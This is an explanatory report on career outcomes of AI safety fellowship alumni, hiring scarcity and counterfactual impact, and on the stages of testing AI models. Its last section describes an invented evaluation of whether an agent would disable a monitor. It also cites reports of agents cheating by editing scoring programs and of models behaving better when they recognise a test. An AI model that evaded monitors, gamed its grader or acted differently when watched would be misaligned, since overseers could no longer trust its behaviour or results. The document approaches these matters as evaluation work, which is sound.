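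### MATS's surveys of its own alumni

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes about their careers, and 72 people (46%) responded. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or AI control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Just over half of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. All respondents had started MATS by summer 2023, before Britain opened its AI institute, so their answers are a poor guide to government hiring now.

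Of a group of 36 MATS fellows who spent April to July 2024 extending their research projects, 18 answered a follow-up survey about five months later. MATS reported that 61% of respondents were working full-time on AI safety, 22% were doing some safety-related work and 17% had no job. Each respondent accounts for more than five percentage points.

Six of the 18 were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, one had co-founded a research organisation and three had no paid position. MATS puts the share who joined established organisations at 6% (one person) in one place and about 17% (three people) in another. The higher figure may include a fellow who took a non-safety technical job at a frontier company.

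Most of this group seem to have kept doing research on less secure terms, rather than moving to testing or government when they couldn't get a research post. MATS listed a lack of backup plans among the common reasons that alumni got stuck. So for some trainees, the realistic alternative to a job at an independent evaluator may have been another year of working alone, or unemployment. But the group was small, it finished more than two years ago, and the half who didn't reply could have done better or worse.

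MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses 106 of the 123 responses, but its table of results is hard to reconcile with the takeaways below it. The table's percentages imply that 101 of the 106 worked at an AI safety organisation and 86 at a frontier company. Someone on a company's safety team might count as both, but surely not that many people would. In the takeaways, the share at AI safety organisations ranges from 50% to somewhat over 80%, depending on the cohort.

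The table also lists all four respondents from the spring 2024 extension as working at frontier companies. As of December 2024, MATS had found no clear case of anyone from that group joining the frontier company they were aiming for. All four could have been hired since, but a mistake in categorizing the answers seems more likely. Neither column is reliable enough to quote.

The table and the takeaways also differ on how MATS helped. In the table, 32 respondents named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. According to the takeaways, connections and résumés dominated, and skills were named less often. If alumni got their jobs mainly through a well-known name and a good reference, the jobs are weak evidence that the training was useful to employers. The table is probably right about the order, since the 2024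 survey also found that more alumni credited MATS with improving their skills (49%) than with giving them credentials that employers recognise (38%). Even so, fewer than a third of the 2025 respondents named skills, and the three answers about reputation and contacts were together named more than twice as often.

### What counts as working in AI safety

Alumni in MATS's 2024 survey classified their own jobs, and one of the 72 (1.4%) chose "capabilities", meaning work that makes AI more powerful. MATS first published the share as 7%, then corrected it. Two more alumni from the same programmes chose the category after MATS had finished its statistics, and counting them would have raised the share to 4.1%.

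According to MATS, one of the three worked on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the first and largest stage of training a model, and another did both alignment and pretraining at Anthropic. The third was working on "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator, which many people would call safety work. Alumni on the safety teams of large AI companies generally chose the alignment category, and some also chose capabilities. Because the numbers are so small, one person's choice of category can double the rate.

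"Working" is also a loose term. The 61% who worked full-time on AI safety after the 2024 extension must include people without an employer, because at most three of the 18 had joined an established organisation. Independent researchers may be doing excellent work, but the 61% doesn't measure a trainee's chance of getting a salaried job.

More recent figures come mostly from advertisements for a programme's next round. In one, MATS put 80% of its pre-2025 alumni in "AI safety/security", and a later one said about 80% worked "directly" in that field. MATS now gives 75% for pre-2026 alumni, but that figure includes more recent graduates and uses a different label, so it isn't clear that the rate has fallen. LASR Labs, a technical research programme, advertises 90%. The employers it lists include the funder Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI team that tests models for dangerous capabilities. LASR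 Labs counts a job on that team as a success, but Ellen, the critic of safety jobs inside AI companies, would presumably count it as a loss.

Readers could decide for themselves which jobs count as alignment work if they had each person's job title and employer. Clay will share the raw profiles on request but won't publish them because they contain personal information.

### How many reached each kind of employer

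UK AISI appears in almost every programme's list of destinations, usually without a number. MATS wrote in the first of those advertisements that more than 200 alumni worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, UK AISI, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research "and more". That total combines company safety teams and research groups with a government institute and two independent evaluators, and it doesn't show how many alumni worked at each type of organisation. LASR Labs names UK AISI, Apollo and the EU AI Act office. GovAI named Google DeepMind, the US Senate and UK AISI among its alumni's destinations in 2025.

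ERA, a fellowship that has supported more than 200 people in technical and governance research, comes closest to publishing a count of where its alumni work. Its *Alumni outcomes* lists 27 alumni with their employers, including three at UK AISI, one at the American institute, one at Apollo and two at RAND. ERA chose these 27 because they work on risks from advanced AI at organisations it considers impactful, so the list can't be used to estimate what share of its fellows got such jobs. The list is also out of date. It uses the American institute's former name and places one alumna at GovAI, although her profile on the same page lists her at Microsoft.

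ARENA surveys participants on the last day of the course, so the results mostly record plans. Of the 26 people who finished the early-summer 2026 course, six had a full-time AI safety job lined up. ARENA notes that all six had their offers before the course began, so it can't take credit for them. Another six were in hiring processes, two of them as a direct result of being at ARENA or in the London office that hosts it. Eight more were applying for jobs and five planned to. On the previous course, which ended in February, four of 29 participants were in hiring processes, one because of the course, and nearly everyone else was applying or planning to. The results don't show which employers these people applied to or whether they were hired.

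There seem to be no usable counts of alumni working in AI security or compute governance. Two ERA alumni at RAND might work on AI chips or on something else. MATS includes security in its definition of success but doesn't report how many alumni work on it. Clay's finding that most alumni working in AI safety are at nonprofits is little help in counting evaluators, because the nonprofits include METR, which is mainly an evaluator, and Redwood Research, which isn't. The finding does suggest that governments employ well under half of the alumni who stay in the field.

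Clay suggests using the dataset to find out which fellowships lead to which employers. Someone could do this for the four alternatives by looking up each person's current job and sorting the jobs into a dozen categories. This would probably take a few days for 647 profiles, and it would give better evidence of who gets these jobs than any of the surveys has.

### What trainees had wanted

MATS applicants' strong preference for experimental work is weak evidence about trainees in general, because they were applying to a research fellowship, and people who already wanted a government job may have applied elsewhere.

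Across ARENA's two 2026 courses, 24 of 55 participants named interpretability as their favourite part and five named evaluations. These preferences may not predict career choices, since people can enjoy a subject for a week without wanting to spend years on it. Some participants in the second course also found the evaluation exercises less polished than the earlier ones, which is a complaint about the teaching rather than the subject. MATS also reported that 52% of presentations in its winter 2023–24 programme were on interpretability, although that partly reflects what its mentors were working on.

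Ryan Kidd of MATS gives a much more favourable figure for government work. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that 87% of the fellowship's alumni were interested in working at a government AI institute and that several were already at UK AISI. Kidd was defending MATS's stipends and took the figure as a sign that the programme recruits people who are happy to work for government wages. The comment doesn't include the wording of the question or the number who answered, and alumni who were interested in a government job may still have preferred others. Still, if the figure is roughly right, few MATS alumni look down on government institutes, and many who join one probably don't feel they have settled for less.

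Some alumni clearly wanted such work. In MATS's 2024 survey, one wrote that they wanted to continue working on AI policy in the US government. Another was thinking of moving into governance because there seemed to be "a huge lack of technical knowledge/experience in the field". Irving and others make the same argument. Other alumni sounded much less free to choose. One had spent years applying for any AI safety job that fitted their constraints and had begun to doubt that they would add anything.

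The most detailed evidence comes from the 2024 extension, where 16 fellows gave their first and second choices for what to do next. About 43% put an existing safety organisation first and about 56% put one second, though this category seems to include some general engineering and capabilities jobs. MATS wrote that most of the group were aiming for a frontier company. It did not report separately how many wanted to work for an evaluator or a government, so a fellow who hoped to join Apollo may be counted with one who hoped to do interpretability at Anthropic.

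These fellows weren't very sure of their plans, with a median certainty of 6.5 out of ten, and most worried about whether they had enough engineering experience for the jobs they wanted. Preferences can also change quickly. At the end of ARENA's early-summer course, 18 of the 26 participants said their career goals had shifted at least partly in five weeks, and four called the change significant. Kidd says it is common, and good, for people to come to MATS without knowing what to do and try something that experts think is worthwhile. For people who arrive undecided, a job at an evaluator might be neither a first choice nor a fallback.

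### Telling a first choice from a fallback

Suppose two trainees join UK AISI's testing staff. One had ranked UK AISI first all along and turned down an alignment team to go there. The other had applied to six research teams, been rejected by all of them and then accepted UK AISI's offer. The two look the same on LinkedIn. Asking them a year later might not reveal the difference, because people tend to grow to like the job they have, and the second trainee may sincerely say it was the right choice.

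To separate them, a programme would have to ask trainees which jobs they want before they start applying. It could ask each person to rank specific kinds of job as if every employer would make an offer, since otherwise people may leave out jobs they don't expect to get. It would also need to record where they applied, which offers they received and which one they took. Without the applications and offers, a trainee who changed their mind halfway through a search would look like one whom research employers had turned down. The programme would also have to follow up with people who don't reply, and repeat the ranking after a year or two to see whether trainees' preferences had shifted towards the job they took.

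No fellowship appears to have published data of this kind. MATS came closest when it surveyed fellows about their plans at the end of the 2024 extension and about their outcomes five months later. But 16 people answered the first survey and 18 the second, and MATS reports how plans compared with outcomes for only a handful of them. Two fellows who had put academia first either entered or continued a PhD, and one who wanted to start an organisation did so. Another who had hoped to join a safety organisation got a job at one and thought it had "probably only happened because of MATS". MATS did not name the employer, so this could have been a research post or a job at an evaluator.

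## How scarce suitable applicants are, and what one more hire adds

The difference a trainee makes by taking one of these jobs depends partly on how easily the employer could have found someone else. Employers in AI safety often say they can't find suitable people, while applicants say they compete with hundreds of others for one vacancy, and there is evidence for both claims.

### What employers advertise for

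*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites the largest study of demand, an analysis of 3,654 advertisements posted on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. 80,000 Hours labels each advertisement with the main skills the job requires, and many have two or three labels, so the shares in a row can add up to more than 100%.

| Employer | Postings | Information security | Software engineering | Research | Policy |
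|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | 48.7% | 39.2% | 37.1% | 14.0% |
| Public sector | 386 | – | 23.6% | 48.2% | 54.9% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | – | – | 46.6% | 29.8% |
| All, including others | 3,654 | 18.7% | 20.7% | 43.0% | 24.4% |

(A dash means that the analysis gives no figure.)

AI companies advertised most often for information security, which has no week of its own in ARENA's course. A research background also seems to matter less in security than elsewhere. Only 28% of the security postings required research skills, compared with nearly half of the postings that required policy or software skills.

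The public-sector row is a poor guide to governments in general, because UK AISI placed 215 of the 386 advertisements. Among the other 171, about three-quarters required policy skills and fewer than 12% required software engineering. So a trainee who wants to write code for a government has had few employers to choose from, at least among the jobs advertised on this board.

The analysis doesn't separate evaluators from other nonprofits, and it has no label for hardware, so it can't show how many vacancies were in compute governance. It also counts vacancies, which are different from shortages. An employer may advertise the same job twice because nobody suitable applied, or hire six people through one advertisement. Many jobs, particularly senior ones, are never posted on a public board.

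### Few openings for beginners

Most of these advertisements are not aimed at people in their first job. According to AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026), eight AI safety organisations had 69 openings between them on 17 June 2026. Four (6%) were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles such as director or head of a department. Only 11 advertisements stated a minimum number of years of experience, and the median minimum was four years.

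The 6% is probably too low. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Method & limitations* (2026) counts a job as open to beginners if its title includes a word like "junior" or "fellow", or if the advertisement asks for two years' experience or less. It leaves jobs like a plain "Research Engineer" with no stated minimum unclassified, and nearly half of the openings were of this sort. Some of those employers would surely consider a strong applicant straight from a fellowship.

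The sample also provides little information about the four alternatives in particular. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Coverage roster* (2026) shows that 24 of the openings were at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and 15 at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Apollo Research had 12, UK AISI six and METR three. Evaluators and a government institute therefore had 21 openings, while organisations working mainly on security or compute governance had none. Because vacancies change over time, one day's count can't be compared directly with a whole year's trainees. But it suggests that a trainee who moves from research to evaluation will still find most employers looking for someone more experienced.

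### What employers say trainees lack

John Teichman's 23 interviews for MATS Research help explain the preference for experience. Senior staff have little time to supervise, so organisations look for people who can work almost unsupervised from the start. They most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong reference from a researcher they know. Academic references count for little because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

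A fellowship can supply such a reference, although some employers thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. The reference probably helps most with evaluators, whose staff often know the mentors, whereas an official on a government hiring panel may never have heard of them.

On the technical side, Teichman's interviewees wanted people who could find their way around a large codebase shared by many engineers. They also wanted "research taste", meaning the judgment to pick a promising question and drop a poor one without constant guidance. ARENA's paired exercises can't teach much of either. Interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years, because AI systems were taking over routine coding and experienced engineers were much better at spotting bad code.

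Many technically strong candidates for governance jobs didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how a policy gets made. Interviewees thought people learn much of this only by working in or near a government. Teichman held fewer interviews about governance than about technical work and describes the results as impressions, so this evidence is weaker than the number 23 suggests. But it fits the job-board figures, in which policy is the skill governments ask for most.

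BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, heard much the same from the managers it interviewed for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. They wanted people who could lead a piece of work and "hit the ground running". Instead of years in AI safety, they would accept a strong record on similar projects elsewhere if the candidate cared about the risks. The article also recommends BlueDot's own free 30-hour course as a strong signal of motivation, a claim that deserves some caution.

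The most encouraging evidence for trainees comes from 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, based on answers from 38 leaders of AI safety organisations. Several said that one to three years' experience in a relevant skill, plus a short course or fellowship, can be enough for a job outside technical research. They also said that policy work needs one to three years' experience.

The same leaders had trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understand AI. Alignment training supplies only the last of these, and only when the trainee is already a European citizen. The shortage of chiefs of staff, for example, doesn't make a junior engineer harder to replace.

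Employers disagree about how a trainee should prove their ability. The leaders in the survey strongly advised publishing work, including blog posts. An employer who commented on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) was sceptical of that advice and preferred applicants who had clearly succeeded at the work the job involves, which usually isn't writing. A trainee who wants a job at an evaluator can largely follow both kinds of advice by building an evaluation and publishing it.

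### Hundreds of applicants and an empty post

*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and with people who hire for it. It describes an organisation that received 670 applications for one post, and also posts that stay open for months. *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* is by someone who had applied for about 25 jobs connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and funds much of AI safety. Every advertisement had drawn hundreds of applicants, and one had drawn more than 1,200.

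Counts like these exaggerate the number of suitable people, because applicants rejected by one employer apply to the next. The programmer's blog Joel on Software (2005) gives an extreme example in which the worst 199 of a million programmers apply for every job. An employer who picks the best of 200 applicants may feel very selective, but has only avoided those 199. AI safety differs in that many rejected applicants are very good, but thirty employers can easily count the same keen trainee.

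Strong applicants may also lack the skills a particular job requires. *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020) discusses a hiring round at the funder Coefficient Giving. More than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed to share the funder's aims. The funder gave 12 of them trials and hired five, although it could easily have paid for more. Todd attributes this to a shortage of people who could do its research without a lot of training, despite the many able applicants.

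Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, gave a similar answer when Nick (2026) asked, in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, how a field with so many excellent applicants could need more people. Barnes said that applicants with great credentials often lack the skills and background knowledge a job needs, and that organisations have too few managers to take on more staff. Nick replied that any employer with 300 good applicants can demand a perfect fit, but that employers who truly felt the urgency would hire imperfect candidates and train them, as technology companies did during the pandemic. If the shortage is of managers, funders could pay for more of them.

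That reply has some merit, but it takes time to turn money into more managers. The people who could train new evaluators are mostly the ones now running the evaluations, so an organisation has to give up some of this year's work to have more staff next year. Some organisations may be too reluctant to do that.

Employers may also be passing over people who could do the work. One commenter in the same discussion thought that many employers gave too much weight to experience inside effective altruism and too little to management experience elsewhere. *New talent* offers some support for this, as five interviewees on the hiring side described screening questions that tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended. Interviewees also reported that some employers openly preferred leaving a post empty to risking the wrong person. There is some reason for this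 caution, since one organisation found that candidates with impressive résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials.

Whether an employer's standards are sensible makes little difference to how much a trainee adds by accepting its offer. If an AI evaluation organization would reject every other candidate, including several who would have done the job well, the post would stay empty without the trainee. The trainee therefore contributes as much as if those candidates had never applied.

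### Putting numbers on one hire

80,000 Hours used to explain counterfactual impact with the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Another surgeon would have performed most of those operations, so the first surgeon saves fewer than 100 additional lives, though the argument doesn't show how many fewer. In its early years, 80,000 Hours sometimes used this argument to imply that a person's direct contribution is close to zero. It withdrew that claim in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) and apologised to anyone whom the argument had put off taking a valuable job.

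An invented example shows what else a trainee would need to know. An evaluator has a vacancy. Over the time that one person would hold the job, a trainee would do work worth 100 units of risk reduction and the runner-up would do work worth 85. If the evaluator would certainly have hired the runner-up, the trainee adds 15. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the evaluator would have turned the runner-up down and left the post empty. The trainee then adds

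0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 100 = 40.5.

The trainee could have spent those years on something else. If independent research would have added 20, the gain from taking the job falls to 20.5. The 20 must also be counterfactual, because very little is lost when a trainee gives up a research post that someone equally good then fills.

The runner-up will also do something else. In the 70% of cases where the runner-up would have had the job, they are now free, and if their next-best option adds 10, the trainee's choice gains another 0.7 × 10 = 7. In the remaining 30% the runner-up wouldn't have got the job anyway, so nothing changes for them. The total is 27.5. In symbols, the gain is

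*T* − (1 − *p*)(*R* − *B*) − *A*,

where *T* is what the trainee achieves in the job, *R* is what the runner-up would have achieved in it, *p* is the chance that the post would have stayed empty, *B* is what the runner-up adds elsewhere and *A* is what the trainee would have added elsewhere.

With the same figures, a trainee who would have added 50 as a researcher lowers the total by 2.5 by taking the job, because 40.5 + 7 − 50 = −2.5. The worry about wasting a scarce ability is about cases like this one.

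### How much better than the runner-up

80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) drew imaginary applicants at random in a spreadsheet, and found that whether a larger pool brings the runner-up closer to the winner depends on how ability varies. If ability is normally distributed, like height, the gap between the top two shrinks as more people apply and settles at a modest 0.3 standard deviations or so. If ability is distributed more like income, with a few people far ahead of everyone else, the gap can widen, because a larger pool is more likely to include one of those exceptional people.

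80,000 Hours suspects that performance in academic research varies widely between people, as income does, but cites some evidence that performance even in complex jobs such as medicine varies much less, as height does. The four alternatives probably include both kinds of work. Many competent engineers would do about equally well at running an established set of tests on each new model. Inventing a test for a danger that nobody has yet measured is closer to research, and the gap between the first and second choice of applicant could be large.

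The gap between a trainee who is hired and the person they displace is usually smaller when an employer hires many people at once, because a trainee who only just gets in displaces someone who only just missed out. In the version of the model with a few exceptional applicants, the gap between tenth and eleventh place was a twentieth of the gap between first and second. This matters most at large employers such as AI companies. Errors in selection also narrow the gap, because an employer who can't measure ability accurately will sometimes hire the weaker candidate.

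In the 2020 conversation with Koehler, Todd said it "wouldn't be crazy" for the top candidate to have twice the impact of the marginal one. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* has the fullest set of employers' own estimates. It asked 25 people at a meeting for leaders in effective altruism how much money would make up for hiring their second choice instead of their first, and how much would make up for leaving the post empty.

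| Average answer | Junior post | Senior post |
|---|---|---|
| First choice rather than second | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| First choice rather than nobody | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

On these averages, the second choice is worth a little over two-thirds as much as the first. A few very high answers pull the averages up. For a junior post, the median respondent seems to have valued hiring the first choice rather than nobody at about five times the value of hiring the first choice rather than the second. That would make the second choice worth about 80% as much as the first, not far from the 85 in the invented example.

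Most of these leaders ran organisations that support the effective altruism community, and some told Rethink Priorities that they found the questions hard to understand. They had also seen how their first choices turned out, but had to imagine how the people they rejected would have done. No comparable figures exist for METR, UK AISI or an AI company's security team.

*New talent* suggests a smaller gap. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates in a round who looked ready for the next stage. Some would have failed a work trial, but with 20 plausible people the second-best is likely to be decent. The managers who leave posts empty evidently see their candidates differently.

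*Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* extends the same reasoning to whether someone should apply at all. Its example is Alice, a software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives about a tenth of her income to charity and would live on savings while looking for a job in AI safety. If candidates don't differ enormously, what she adds by getting a job doesn't make up for her lost pay and donations, however many people she beats. But if a few candidates are vastly better than the rest, beating a large field suggests she may be one of them, and the gamble can be worth taking.

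But then far too many people would gamble on applying. In one version of the model, the field would do best with about 11,600 applicants, but individuals would find it worth applying until there were more than 178,000. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured how widely ability varies in AI safety. The conclusion that most people like Alice should keep donating doesn't easily extend to trainees who have just finished a fellowship, because they have much less to lose.

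### Whether the post would have stayed empty

In the example, the chance that the post would otherwise stay empty raised the trainee's contribution more than the trainee's lead over the runner-up did. The next table shows what the trainee adds before counting what either person would do elsewhere. It uses the same invented scale, which sets what the trainee achieves in the job at 100.

| Runner-up would achieve | Post certain to be filled | 30% chance it stays empty | 60% chance it stays empty |
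|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 33.5 | 62 |
| 85 | 15 | 40.5 | 66 |
| 67 | 33 | 53.1 | 73.2 |

If the employer would certainly hire someone else in the trainee's place, the value the trainee adds depends mainly on how good the runner-up is. But when the post would otherwise have a 60% chance of staying empty, even an excellent runner-up makes little difference to that value.

Few posts stay empty permanently. More often the employer searches for longer, which also increases what a trainee adds, but by less. Suppose the trainee would hold a job at an evaluator for two years, and that their work over that time is worth 100 and the runner-up's would be worth 85. If the evaluator would need four more months to find someone as good as the runner-up, that person would do 20 months' work instead of 24, worth about 71, so the trainee adds about 29 rather than 15.

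How often this happens is unknown. *New talent* reports that posts stay open for months but gives no count, and its interviewees were mostly seeking work in fields such as operations and policy. Rethink Priorities' respondents valued a second-choice junior hire at a median of $95,000, which Rethink Priorities noted was close to what such a hire might cost. Some employers may therefore reasonably prefer to hire nobody, and junior posts may stay empty more often than the number of applicants suggests.

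A job is more likely to stay vacant when its requirements shrink the pool of applicants. *Talent Constraints* notes that some government jobs require a policy or law degree as well as citizenship and a clearance, and that policy staff usually have to live in the capital. A trainee who meets these requirements may have few competitors. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* suggests that a machine-learning expert who is willing to work in government will probably find a job that could have gone unfilled. Its author, a civil servant, once took an important job that might otherwise have been vacant for a couple of months. However, a new trainee isn't quite the kind of expert the essay describes, and would have to be good enough for the government to prefer hiring them to leaving the job vacant.

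*Talent Constraints* finds strong demand for security staff and very few programmes that train them, so an experienced security engineer is hard to replace. This doesn't show whether an AI company would prefer an alignment trainee with a few months' security practice or an engineer from a bank, and the need for either could change as AI systems take over more of the work. There are no figures on vacancies or applicants in compute governance. Many applicants for junior testing jobs at evaluators are likely to come from the same fellowships and have similar skills, so the person hired may well be only slightly better than the runner-up.

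### What the trainee and the runner-up would do instead

The evidence on demand doesn't show what either person would have done without the job. For trainees, the best hint is still the small MATS group that extended its projects in 2024. A third of its members who answered the later survey were doing independent research.

*Counterfactual impact* gives a reason not to worry much about taking a job someone else would have filled. A software developer whom one charity turns down can go to a second charity, which would otherwise have hired someone less skilled, who can then go to a third. One extra good candidate therefore slightly improves the staff of each organisation in this chain. On this account, it hardly matters if an AI evaluation organisation's second choice was as good as the trainee it hired, because another organisation gets the second choice.

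Koehler objected in 2020 that if there are only a hundred good jobs and the trainee takes the hundredth, the runner-up has nowhere useful to go. Todd agreed that this could happen and would make people more replaceable, though the runner-up could still take an ordinary job and donate part of the salary. AI safety now has many more trainees than research posts, so at least for junior people it looks more like Koehler's case than it probably did then.

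The runner-up may even do harm. *Hiring avoid the candidate bystander effect* points out that a successful candidate can't know whether the runner-up is a couple of rejections away from taking a job that makes AI more powerful, or is about to run out of money and give up on altruistic work. In the invented example, a runner-up who did 20 units of harm would cut the trainee's contribution by 14.

The value of a hire also depends on what the runner-up does instead. If a trainee beats another trainee to a job at METR, the other will probably keep looking for work in AI safety. If a trainee beats a bank's security engineer to a job protecting model weights, the engineer will probably stay at the bank and contribute nothing to the field. *Altruistic organizations should consider counterfactuals* argues that employers should consider this when choosing between candidates. A committed candidate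 would probably do something valuable anyway, which is a reason to hire the other one. An AI company that followed this advice might choose an equally good engineer from the bank over an alignment trainee, and AI safety as a whole would be better off.

Todd concluded that most people should spend little time on such calculations. Being replaceable might halve someone's impact, but it is far more uncertain whether an organisation's work matters at all and whether the person is suited to it. For a trainee who does want to know, 80,000 Hours suggested in 2015 asking the employer what it would do if the trainee said no. A manager who would call the next candidate that afternoon is in a very different position from one who would advertise again in the spring, and most managers with an offer outstanding already know which applies to them.

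## How much carries over to testing AI models

Testing AI models is closer to alignment research than security, compute governance or government work is. ARENA's participants practise with Inspect, the UK AISI library that METR also builds on. But a trainee will be much better prepared for some stages of an evaluation than for others.

A hypothetical case illustrates the stages. An AI developer lets AI agents do much of its programming and uses monitoring software that raises an alarm when an agent misbehaves. A small team at an independent evaluator wants to know whether the developer's newest model could turn off the monitor unnoticed, and whether it would ever do so without being told to.

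### From a threat to a set of tasks

The team begins with the harm and works backwards. It worries that agents could start running inside the company without anyone knowing, the danger METR examined in its *Frontier Risk Report*. To do this, an agent would need computing power, a way past the monitor and a way to survive an attempt to shut it down. The team focuses on the monitor because METR has already shown that a person can beat one. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately.

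A trainee who has spent months reading about scheming should be good at this stage. In its advert for research jobs, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, METR says it wants people who ask how a finding will generalise to future models and who notice subtle flaws in a method, both habits that good mentors teach.

Other threats call for different knowledge. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's new AI safety law covers models that help someone make a biological weapon or carry out cyberattacks unsupervised, as well as models that evade their developer's control. Alignment trainees usually can't judge, as a microbiologist can, whether a model's advice about a laboratory procedure would work, so on a biology team they will mostly build what someone else has designed. That work is in demand too, and in autumn 2026 UK AISI was looking for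 a senior software engineer for its chemical and biological team.

The team then writes two versions of its task. In one, it tests ability by telling the agent to disable the monitor without setting off the alarm. In the other, it gives the agent an ordinary programming job that the monitor obstructs and doesn't mention disabling anything, to see what the model tends to do.

The team also has to know how hard the tasks are. AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research* defines METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, as the task length, in working time for a human expert, at which an agent has a given predicted chance of success. To calculate it, METR needs to know how long each task takes a person. The tasks behind its original measurements mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February, and models had nearly exhausted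 even an expanded set, so METR now needs much longer tasks. Writing a multiple-choice test, as ARENA's participants do, is poor preparation for recruiting specialists and paying them to spend a week on one problem.

### Building the environment and the scoring

The agent needs a convincing copy of a company to work in, with servers, a shared codebase, colleagues' messages and a working monitor. The team also needs a program that checks at the end of each run whether the monitor is still on. Everything must reset between runs, and many copies must run at the same time.

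ARENA teaches enough Inspect for someone to build a small version of this. Doing it reliably at scale is ordinary, difficult software engineering. METR (2026) advertised for an infrastructure engineer to keep many thousands of isolated test environments running simultaneously. The job required at least eight years' experience with cloud systems, while familiarity with "the wacky world of AI safety" was only a bonus. METR has open-sourced Hawk, its platform for running evaluations in the cloud, so a smaller team can avoid some of this work.

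Bad engineering can produce a false finding. If the simulated server crashes in a fifth of the runs, for example, the monitor is still on in those runs when the scoring program checks. The program then records that the agent failed to disable it, and the model looks safer than it is. A fellow writing code for a single paper can sometimes fix such problems by hand, but a tester who will run the same evaluation on next month's model needs the code to catch them.

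The environment also has to be secure against outsiders. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

### Getting the model's best performance

If the agent fails to disable the monitor when told to, the team has learned little until it has tried hard to make the agent succeed, which testers call elicitation. They rewrite the instructions, add tools, allow more time and attempts, and sometimes fine-tune the model on similar tasks. They also read the failed runs to find out why each one failed, such as whether the agent never looked for the monitor's settings or found them and then ran out of time.

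Alignment training is probably most useful for testing AI models. ARENA's agent exercises are good practice, and fellows who deliberately create a misaligned model get months more practice. Many software engineers with ten years' experience have done much less of this work. Neither group can learn from a course when to stop testing, which requires judging whether the effort matches what a real attacker, or a future user with better tools, would put in.

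### Cheating and recognising the test

An agent may also get a high score by cheating, for instance by editing the scoring program. METR found that in some apparently successful runs of its longer tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. Testers therefore have to check the records of a run for cheating, either by reading them or by using another model to search them. METR has made a recruiting puzzle out of this problem, which appears on the maths video channel 3Blue1Brown's page *METR*. Entrants either speed up a piece of code for a graphics chip or try to get a high score by cheating without the AI reviewer detecting it. A trainee who has studied reinforcement learning has probably seen models exploit a badly chosen reward, and will know roughly where to look.

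The opposite problem is a model that behaves well because it has recognised the test. METR wrote in early 2026 that AI systems typically recognise when they are being tested and behave better then. It was considering very realistic simulations, though it didn't know whether these were feasible. It was also exploring ways to detect when a model is reasoning about being tested, such as reading the model's written reasoning or using activation probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a pattern in the model's internal activity.

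Interpretability is the favourite subject on ARENA's course, but Apollo Research told applicants in *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* that it was not hiring for interpretability jobs. Someone trained in interpretability may still be valuable to an evaluator because they can build probes, a standard tool of the field, if the developer gives outsiders access to the model's internals.

In the invented case, the team runs the second version of its task 60 times. In 20 runs, the agent remarks in its reasoning that the servers look artificial. It disables the monitor in three runs, all among the other 40. The team can report both figures, 3 in 60 and 3 in 40, but it can't rule out that the agent was also suspicious in some of those 40 runs and didn't write it down.

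### What sixty runs can show

The agent disabled the monitor in 3 of the 60 runs, or 5%. The true rate, which the team would find if it could run the test forever, may be quite different. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time. The lower end here is about 1%, the rate at which three or more failures in 60 runs would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is about 14%, the rate at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. A company could therefore cite this test to suggest that its model misbehaves once in a hundred runs, and a critic could cite it to suggest once in seven.

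The shortcut in many textbooks is unreliable with so few failures. It gives

5% ± 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 60),

or −0.5% to 10.5%. A negative rate is impossible, and the upper end is too low.

Suppose the agent had left the monitor alone every time. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, that chance first drops below 5% at 299 runs, so the team needs about 300 runs without a failure to say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. With one failure, it needs 473.

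| Result | True rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 failures in 60 runs | between 1% and 14% |
| 0 failures in 60 runs | below 4.9% |
| 0 failures in 299 runs | below 1% |
| 1 failure in 473 runs | below 1% |
| 0 failures in 2,995 runs | below 0.1% |

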